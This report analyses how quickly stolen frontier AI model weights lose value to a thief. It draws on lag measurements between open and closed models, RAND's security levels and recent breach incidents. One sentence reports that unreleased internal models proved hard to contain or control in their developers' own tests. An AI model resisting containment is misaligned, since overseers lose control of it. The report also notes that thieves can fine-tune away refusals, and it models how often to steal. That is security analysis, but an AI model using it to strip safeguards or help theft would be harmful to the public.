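# Stolen AI model weights: how fast they lose value, and what changes when the model can do AI research

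## What does a thief of model weights get, and why is its value disputed?

A large AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a computer turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, in which the weights set how strongly each value affects the next. The computer then picks a likely next word or fragment of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Everything the model can do, from translating a letter to finding a fault in a program, depends on the weights. Developers keep them in a file, and anyone who has a copy, with suitable software and chips, can run the model.

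Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access instead. Customers send text and get text back, while the weights stay on machines the company controls. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to run. Nobody needs to steal these open-weight models, so the value of a theft is in question only for the secret ones. Some people think a stolen copy matters little after some months, because it falls behind the frontier (the most capable models existing at a given time, released or not). Others think this reasoning fails for a model that can do AI research, since the thief can use it to develop its successors.

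### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

Training sets the weights, which start as more or less random numbers. The computer gives the network a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, developers have the model attempt tasks, such as programming problems, and adjust the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

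*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, a GPU-year being one AI chip working for a year. It gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of leading closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even that understates what a thief avoids paying, because figures for direct training cost leave out talent and infrastructure, as the RAND study's lead author, Sella Nevo, pointed out in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

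Running a finished model is far cheaper than training it, because the weights no longer change and each fragment of text (a "token") needs only one pass through the network. In 2024 RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The cost of heavy use still adds up, and a thief who wants thousands of copies working around the clock needs a great many chips. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, because the file takes up terabytes and fits on a few ordinary hard drives. The copy works exactly as well as the original. Nevo noted that nobody monitors a model running on the thief's own machines, and that further training can remove any refusals the developer built in.

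Model weights differ in two ways from fissile material, to which people often compare them. First, weights are easy to copy. Large plants produce enriched uranium and plutonium slowly, so someone who steals enough for one bomb can't easily make more, and the owner's inventory will show the loss. Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place, can make more copies or pass them on, and cannot be made to give them all back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to convey this in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness by asking readers to imagine the Nazis with "an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made in Los Alamos". Even duplicate bombs would be a fixed stock, though, whereas only the supply of chips limits how many copies of a model can run. Second, and to the thief's disadvantage, a stolen model keeps its abilities, but its value in a race depends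 on what everyone else has by then. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and an old bomb is still dangerous after a rival builds a better one.

### What the file leaves out

According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, having the weights is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". That is close to right for someone who only wants to use the model, but wrong for someone who wants to build the next one. The developer still has the people, knowledge and machinery that went into training the model, known as the development pipeline, and the stolen file contains very little of it.

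| Part of the pipeline | What it contributes | In the stolen file? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the current model | The finished product, and a starting point for further training | Yes |
| Architecture | The layout of the network: how many layers, how they connect | Partly |
| Code | Software for training models and for running them on many chips at once | No |
| Training data | The text and other material the model learned from | No |
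| Training environments | Practice tasks with automatic scoring | No |
| Algorithmic secrets | Unpublished methods for training better models, or training them more cheaply | No, apart from traces |
| Research staff | Ideas, experiments, and judgement about which results to trust | No, unless the model can do their work |
| Compute | The chips for experiments, training and running models | No |

Lacking the architecture is the thief's smallest problem. RAND's team thought an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. Nevo said in the interview that one cannot always infer it fully, but he counted it among the "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. It is also easier to steal separately, since an engineer can remember the main details. Lacking the data, methods and chips is more serious, and the value of the theft depends largely on how much of these the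 thief can get by other means.

### The two views

The current dispute goes back to Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which contains both sides of it. He wrote that protecting weights did not matter much yet, because stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would not help the Chinese government much. The scenario that worried him most was China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress fit into months. He argued that China could immediately use the copy to automate its own research, even if it had been far behind, and that any American lead "would vanish".

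His remark about GPT-4 rests on an argument about the thief's lag, meaning the number of months since the leader had a model as good as the thief's best one now. If the lag is eight months, stealing the leader's current model lets the thief catch up at once. But a thief who had carried on at the old pace would have built an equally good model eight months later, and from then on the stolen copy adds nothing. The copy's useful life, meaning the time during which it beats anything the thief could otherwise build or download, therefore cannot be longer than the lag, as long as the leader and the thief both keep their pace and the thief learns nothing from the copy that speeds up its own work. It may be shorter if an open-weight model of the same quality is released sooner. On this view, the stolen model is useful for a while and then obsolete, and the leader's advantage lies in the pipeline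 that keeps producing new models.

When Rodriguez raised this objection, Nevo accepted that it was relevant to competition between countries, but said that a stolen model might still give an attacker "years of advantage" over where they would otherwise have been. By the arithmetic above, that holds only for a thief who is years behind. Nevo's main worry was that a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one. That is a strong reason to guard weights, whoever is right about competition between countries.

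The opposing view is that a stolen model can produce most of what else the thief lacks if it can do the work of AI researchers. Researchers devise the methods, write much of the code, build the training environments and decide which data to use, and the thief can run many copies of the model to do the same. The argument that stolen weights soon lose their value assumes that the thief keeps developing AI at its old pace, which would no longer be the case. The thief may stop using the original model within months and still be better off for years, because that model helped build its replacements.

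A defender of the first view can reasonably reply that the leader has the same automated researcher, along with all the code, data and unpublished methods it was designed to work with, and quite possibly more chips. The thief could therefore still advance more slowly. The two sides of the dispute also often have different models in mind. One is thinking of a useful assistant, and the other of a model that can run a research programme with little human help. A wide range of models could fall between these, speeding up research without taking it over, and neither of Aschenbrenner's examples covers that range.

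He later qualified his stronger claim, that the lead would vanish. He allowed that the United States might still "squeak out" ahead, and contrasted a lead of one or two years with one of one or two months. He considered the shorter lead dangerous because it leaves no time to make very capable systems safe, but it is still a lead. His argument also depends on more than the theft, because he expected China to be able to build power plants and data centres faster than the United States, and perhaps to be less cautious. All of this was a forecast about a model that did not exist in June 2024, and he offered no measurement of how fast a thief would progress with one. The essay set the terms of the argument, but evidence for or against its claims has to come from other sources.

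### RAND's security levels

People discussing how well a company protects its weights usually refer to a scale from the RAND study. For the study, Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might get at weights. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, each able to do everything the class below it can. The scale has five security levels, each defined as the protection needed to withstand the matching class of attacker.

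| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations of the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most here, because a state is the thief most likely to have the chips and the motive to build successors. RAND's experts judged that eight of the 38 attack methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).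 Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic had already said that the scope of its safeguards excluded nation-state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws.

### The public record of thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, so the argument over their value had no clear case to draw on. RAND's team did count at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. They cite a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, close to GPT-4 in performance, whose leak Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

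For the frontier developers, nothing made public by early December 2026 changes that finding, though several incidents came close to a theft of weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, but not a model (attacksurfaceai, *Closing the AI Security Gap*). In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was then open only to selected organisations. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (The Week, *AI arms race*). These users could run the model, but there is no report that they took the weights. American companies have also complained to the authorities about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs without taking the weights (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier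 AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

The nearest thing to a weight theft in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's November update, which said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), specifies that the intruders gained access to incomplete model weights. This somewhat weakens the December 2025 finding for the industry as a whole, though access to a file does not prove that anyone copied it.

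Even if they did, the case has little bearing on the dispute. The files were incomplete and belonged to customers. At least one large customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to serve open-weight models, which anyone can download. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group, and that Fireworks linked the attacks to a wider trade in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. People in that trade want someone else to pay for the computing and have no use for a research programme.

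The scarcity of public reports of stolen weights is weak evidence that no one has stolen a frontier model. Many national security experts told RAND's team that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such attackers usually go undiscovered for years. Fireworks, which was attacked by ordinary criminals, first announced that it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, but corrected this about a month later.

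## How quickly does a stolen model lose its value?

A stolen model gives its thief an advantage only until the thief could build or download something as good, so its useful life depends on the thief's lag, L. From this the thief loses the set-up time, s, needed to find enough chips, write or install the software that spreads the model across them, and get it all working:

useful life ≈ L − s

If the lag is again eight months and set-up takes one month, a model stolen on the day it comes out is useful for seven months. A model stolen three months after release is useful for only four. The one month for set-up is a guess, and a thief short of chips could need much longer.

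A stolen model keeps its value longer if it has not yet been released. Outsiders can compare a laboratory only with models they can see, so their estimate that it is eight months behind measures its lag behind released models. Suppose such a laboratory steals a model four months before release. The thief's own programme will match that model eight months after the release, or 12 months after the theft. Setting up the stolen model takes one month, which leaves the thief with an 11-month advantage over its own programme. If the leader always finishes its models four months before releasing them, the thief's true lag is 12 months.

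### Who gains most

By this rule, theft is worth most to those furthest behind. A laboratory two months behind the leader would get one month's use from a stolen model, while a country three years behind would get almost three years, if it had the chips to run the model.

Open-weight models limit how far a thief can lag behind the leading models. A country with no AI laboratory can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, and then be only as far behind as that model is. For most thieves, the relevant lag is therefore that of the best open-weight model. The lag is shorter only for a laboratory whose own models are ahead of the open-weight ones.

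This limit on a stolen model's useful life holds only while developers keep publishing strong models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves. *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, an August 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, says the White House was reportedly planning to extend its AI framework to open-weight models once they can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos models. If open releases stopped, a stolen model would stay useful for years instead of months to anyone without a good laboratory of their own.

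### How far behind the followers are

The newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that combines many tests into one score. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, or 93 days behind if the count runs to 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

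These dates also show how long a thief could have benefited from stealing a real model. A thief who took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when it appeared in June 2026 would have had at most 148 days before a better model by this index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was free to download. A thief who took Claude Fable 5.1, which reached Kimi's level at the start of September, would have had at most 64 days, and a month of set-up would have used nearly half of them.

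Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The test was lenient: Epoch recalculated its index many times on randomly resampled benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. The stricter test suits the question here better, since a thief has no reason to replace a stolen model with one that only might be as good.

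Epoch's other figures support this. Over those months, the open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points takes about seven months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, got a longer lag for one of the strongest Chinese models of the spring. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as pupils and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

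p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so that a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which let it compare models across five fields on one scale. DeepSeek V4 came out level with GPT-5, then eight months old. GPT-5.5, the best model CAISI tested, had more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

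### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 looked about as good as American models only two months old. It did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a programming test that CAISI built and kept private. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek conceded in its own technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind, a larger gap than its benchmark results suggested.

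*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This is probably because developers of open models tune them more heavily towards tests that everyone can see. The private results should matter more to a thief who wants a model for real work, so estimates from public benchmarks probably overstate how quickly a stolen model loses value.

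A good benchmark score doesn't always mean a model is useful. The LessWrong analysis found the smallest gap between open and closed models around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. But according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), nobody did economically valuable work with R1. They regard the open models of summer 2026 as the first that can do many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic built its revenue. If they are right, someone who stole a good closed model for programming in early 2025 would have kept its advantage for far longer than the benchmarks suggested.

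The lag also varies by field. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both examined the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI judged it similar to a six-month-old American model overall and to a four-month-old one in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found a lag of four months on short hacking tasks, but almost seven on its "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a long attack unaided. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Still, a thief who wants a model for long unaided attacks would give up more by switching from the stolen model to the free one.

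Axios covered Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, under a headline calling it nearly as good at hacking as American AI (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In October, after more testing, Barry's Epoch analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

In August 2026, the research group SecureBio estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 8.1 months behind the closed frontier in biology, according to Transformer. SecureBio's earlier *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gave a figure of around four months, but that was for the capabilities of open-weight models in general. By Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release, so the same model can be about three months behind overall and eight months behind in the field where a theft might do most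 harm.

People who follow the competition with China give a similar range of estimates. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* cited this alongside Stanford University's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the lead. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in July that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and guessed six. None of the three offered a measurement as detailed as CAISI's or Epoch's. Sacks's range is closest to what the private tests show.

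| Source | Follower | Field | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 (2 at release) |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, partly private tests | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; hacking | 6; 4 |
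| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| SecureBio, August 2026 | Kimi K3 | Biology | 8.1 |
| David Sacks, June 2026 | China | General (his judgement) | 6 to 9 |

If set-up takes a month, these figures give a newly released model a useful life of one to eight months for a thief. The best guess is four to seven months for a thief who relies on open-weight models and wants to use the copy for serious work.

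The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch's average was three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, while AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven. In June 2026 the AI company Doubleword extended the trend on one benchmark and predicted, partly as a joke, that the lag would disappear around 3 December. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) also reported that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured the lag at 93 days on 3 December.

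### The speed of the frontier

A stolen model can be useful to the thief and still be far behind the leader. It falls behind once the leader has something better, and in 2026 that happened quickly. In March the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments function. People could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1%. By November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70%, according to two posts by Mowshowitz that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. A thief who had copied the best model available in March and left it unchanged would still have had a model that scored under 1%.

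Scores on a single new test exaggerate how fast a stolen model falls behind, since they tend to stay near zero for a while and then shoot up. Measures built to rise steadily show slower but still rapid change. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models were beating that projection. At that rate, a stolen copy in use for seven months can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader's newest model can.

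This speed doesn't by itself shorten a stolen model's useful life, which depends on when the thief's alternatives catch up. If the followers speed up along with the leader, they stay the same number of months behind, but each month covers more progress. Mowshowitz wrote that "the months are denser now" when discussing Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than its predecessors had been.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) can be used to roughly convert open models' lag in months into a gap in capability. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. It found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models were 4.4 months behind. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models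 can. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 2.8. A theft could therefore become more valuable even if the stolen model stayed ahead of open models for no longer.

### Why a short lag makes theft look pointless

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick survey of possible motives, Dave Banerjee suggested that a thief might sell the weights to another country for $100 million or more, but he doubted they were worth that much. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, the buyer can get nearly the same thing for free by waiting. He was equally sceptical about selling access to the public, because a state like Russia has fewer chips and no economies of scale, and so couldn't match OpenAI's prices.

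The value of a stolen copy is also doubtful because anyone with a credit card can use a released model. Compared with a subscription, stealing the model adds only freedom from monitoring, refusals and the risk of being cut off. These benefits are small for a company that wants help with its software or a government department that wants its letters translated. They matter more to a spy agency or a criminal, or to a laboratory the developer refuses to serve.

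High running costs can also shorten a stolen model's useful life. AISI compared two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. Those figures use advertised prices. A thief pays only for chips and electricity, so the difference in the thief's costs is smaller. But a thief with few chips might well give up a large stolen model for a slightly weaker free one that runs on a fraction of the hardware.

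Banerjee's argument is sound, but it depends on the lag being about two months. The lag was that short by Raschka's index on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, but not for DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's tests or for Kimi K3 in biology. A buyer who would otherwise wait eight months for a free substitute might reasonably pay a lot for the stolen model, especially if they expect a war or an election in that time. Banerjee made an exception for unreleased models, which can be worth much more.

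### Some dangers do not age

The value discussed so far depends on how much better a stolen model is than what the thief could otherwise have. Nevo worried mainly about what a model can do in absolute terms, which doesn't change. A model good enough to help someone with a little training make a biological weapon will still be good enough five years later. Better models elsewhere reduce that danger only if they help someone develop a treatment or prevent the attack.

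Safeguards do little to stop a thief from misusing a stolen model. Monitoring and request filters run on the developer's machines, so they don't come with the weights, and AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

Open-weight models weaken this argument for guarding secret ones, because attackers don't need to steal a model if they can download an equally capable one that will answer the same questions. SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 questions it had written, ranging from harmless to dangerous biology. Some closed models refused almost all the dangerous questions, whereas the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. Kimi K3, which came out later, refused 26.9% of hazardous biology prompts, compared with more than 90% for the top closed models. SecureBio concluded that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical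 security if an equally capable open model will answer.

Theft can still make the danger arrive sooner. If a closed model is the first to cross some threshold in biology, and open models cross it eight months later, someone who steals the closed model on the first day has eight months before others can get such a model without permission. For a model well past the threshold, the harm caused by the theft therefore lasts only until open models catch up, although the danger itself is permanent. That limit disappears if open developers learn to leave the dangerous knowledge out or stop publishing such models.

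Hacking ability loses value differently, because defenders can repair software. The developers of the Firefox browser had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic reported that they used it to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Someone who stole the model that April could have searched for the same flaws, but each week of delay would have left fewer to find. AISI points out that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to do such work. A thief who steals a new model early takes away some of that time. If the thief is slow to set the model up, it loses more of its value than the rule suggests, because it is most useful for hacking in the first month.

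Fixes take time to reach users, though. In October 2026 Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed a single click from the victim. An attacker can thus use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Old hospital computers and factory controllers may go without fixes for years, so a model that no longer finds new flaws in Firefox can remain dangerous to them.

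An older model can also look for flaws in new programs. It is less likely to find any if the defenders have already checked the code with a stronger model, which they can do if its developer gives them access. A stolen model's value for hacking probably falls quickly against companies that keep their defenses up to date and slowly against others.

A thief might not be able to replace a stolen hacking model with the latest free one if open developers held this ability back. Moonshot deliberately limited what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do in cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the model still performed as well on three new cyber ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which was at the frontier in June. Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November,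 five months later, so AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months still holds.

That also answers a doubt AISI raised in July. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and it could not tell whether open models would reproduce them. At the end of July, open models were still far behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 produced no complete attacks on the 41 browser flaws in one test, while the best closed models averaged 20. A thief holding one of those closed models would have had a real advantage that summer, but much less of one by the end of the year.

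### Why unreleased models are the better target

All the measured lags compare followers with models that the leaders have released. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that the leaders may have had better models earlier, and there is good reason to think so. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra, a model that may have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's safety rules. The company also paused some internal use of Astra, so staff were already using it before outsiders could buy access.

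By late November the difference had apparently grown. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report is based on employees' accounts and gives no measurement, in months or on any test, of how far ahead the internal models are. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

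Each month a company waits before releasing a model adds a month to a stolen copy's useful life, as in the example where seven months became 11. If the company never releases the model, the copy stays useful until a follower independently builds an equally capable model.

A stolen model may keep its value longer than usual if its developer hasn't released it. Competitors have stayed close behind the leading developers partly through distillation, but they can't distil a model they can't query. The thief can't rent the model either, which removes one argument against stealing it. If the model is good at hacking, most defenders won't yet have used it to look for flaws in their own systems. Banerjee thought an unreleased model was most worth stealing if it also speeds up AI research. He imagined a future "GPT-8" that makes its developer's research five times faster and gives a thief the same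 speedup. In that case, the simple rule for how long a stolen model stays useful no longer works.

An unreleased model also has drawbacks for a thief. It may be unfinished, and the internal models Axios described had been hard to contain or control in the companies' own tests. A thief would face that problem while knowing less about the model than the people who trained it.

Followers have unreleased models too. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June that Chinese developers might well have very good ones in private. Outsiders can measure only the lag between public models. Suppose that lag is eight months, and the leader keeps its models back for four months and the follower for two. The true lag between the two laboratories is then 8 + 4 − 2 = 10 months.

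## What is missing from the weights, and can the thief get it another way?

The estimate of useful life so far assumes that the thief leaves the stolen model unchanged and gets nothing more from the leader. A capable thief would train the copy further and look for the parts of the development pipeline that are missing from the weights.

### What the file gives away

A weights file stores its numbers in blocks called tensors, each belonging to one part of the network. Contributors to the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* pointed out that a thief would see at least the number of tensors and the size of each, and would probably find names that hint at what they do. This information reveals the model's size and much of its layout. Some details are not in the weights, such as the simple function the network applies to its numbers between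 layers, but a thief can guess these if the model follows a standard design.

An unusual design would be harder to reconstruct. One contributor guessed that it could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the developer had built in. That range is so wide that the effort required is largely unknown. The contributor recalled that even Google's open-weight model Gemma took a fair amount of work to run properly, although Google had published a paper describing the model and some code, which was faulty. The difficulty of reconstruction may not matter much in practice, since the same contributor thought that anyone who can reach the weights can probably take important parts of the code as well.

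The model's size and layout are valuable in themselves, because the developer chose them after many trial runs that the thief doesn't have to repeat. But the file holds no record of the designs the developer tried and rejected. The thief has to use computing time rerunning those experiments to learn which promising ideas fail at large scale, which the developer already knows.

The training data is missing too. A model can repeat some passages that appeared many times in training, but these are a tiny part of the trillions of words it learned from, and a thief could learn little from them about how the developer selected and mixed the rest. The thief doesn't get the training environments either, though the model keeps the skills it gained from them.

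It is less clear whether a thief could learn the developer's methods. Banerjee thought that weights reveal the architecture "but not much else", with two exceptions. If a developer trains a model on its own internal documents, the model may have learned some of the company's unpublished methods, and a thief could ask it about them. The same could happen with a model that keeps learning while in use, because its weights would retain some of the information it works with. A reader of Banerjee's post doubted that current models have learned much about how their developers trained them.

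Models sold to the public probably don't contain their developer's secrets, since a company has good reason to keep them out. A model also doesn't absorb its developer's code by working on it, because it reads the files it needs for each task and its weights stay the same. Secrets are more likely to be in the weights of a model that a company builds for its own research and never releases, because knowledge of the company's methods would make it better at that research. A thief who wants to build successors would want this kind of model.

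### Improving the copy

The cheapest way to change a stolen model is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training for a particular job. Fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals and improve its performance in a narrow field, but it adds little to its general ability. A fine-tuned copy therefore falls behind the leading developer's newer models almost as quickly as an unmodified one.

Longer training can do more. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3, a model it had published less than a month earlier, on problems whose answers a computer could check. A thief could likewise improve a stolen model without paying for the first and largest stage of training, but would need its own training environments and a good supply of chips.

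How far the thief could improve the stolen model depends on which stage of training contributes most to a model's ability, and researchers are unsure which one does. If most of it comes from practice on tasks, a thief with good training environments could keep improving the copy for a long time. If most of it comes from the first stage, when the model learns from text, the improvements will run out, and the thief would fall behind as soon as the leader trained a better model from scratch.

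Further training may also add little to the copy's useful life, because the thief could give the same training to an open-weight model. If the best open-weight model is eight months behind and the training improves both models equally, the stolen model stays ahead for the same seven months as before. The thief ends up with a better model, but the improvement comes from its own training environments and chips. The theft helps more if the stolen model gains more than the open-weight model from the same training, which is plausible because it starts out stronger, but not certain.

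The thief can also use the stolen model to teach its own models. The stolen model can write examples for them to imitate, invent practice tasks and grade their attempts. This makes up for some of the missing data and environments, and the thief's models keep what they learned even after the stolen one is out of date. The thief is better placed to do this than a paying customer, because the thief can see all the model's reasoning and the probability it gave to every possible word, while the customer usually sees only the final text.

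A model that only imitates another usually ends up somewhat weaker than its teacher, so imitation can bring the thief's own models close to the stolen model's level but not beyond it. Practice tasks can take them further if the scoring is reliable. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a model that practises programming can become better at it than the model that set the exercises. In fields where only the stolen model can score the work, the thief's models will tend to learn its mistakes along with its strengths.

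None of these uses gives the thief the methods the leader discovers after the theft. The thief has to invent them, perhaps by using the stolen model as a researcher, or get them from the leader some other way.

### Stealing again

A thief whose copy is falling behind can try to take a newer one. Suppose that it copies the leader's best model every T months and needs d months to put each copy to use. The delay d consists of the set-up time s plus however long the copying takes. On the day a copy starts work, it is as good as the leader's best model of d months ago, so the thief's lag is d. The lag then grows by a month every month. When the next copy is ready, T months later, it has reached T + d:

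d ≤ lag ≤ T + d

With a theft every six months and a delay of one month, the lag ranges from one to seven months and averages four. If thefts are too far apart, the thief will do better with its own or an open-weight model towards the end of each cycle, so its lag never exceeds L, the number of months those models are behind. For the stolen model to always be better than those, the thief must steal at least every L − d months, where d is the delay. The averages below assume the thief's other models are eight months behind.

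| Months between thefts (T) | Delay in months (d) | Lag of the stolen copy | Thief's average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 to 7 | 4 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 to 13 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 to 10 | 6.7 |

Even one theft a year cuts the average lag from eight months to six. The delay matters as much as the number of thefts. A thief who steals twice a year with a four-month delay each time does worse than one who steals once a year with a one-month delay. These figures assume the frontier advances smoothly, but real models arrive in steps. A thief who steals just after the leader finishes a new model will therefore do better than the averages, and one who steals just before will do worse.

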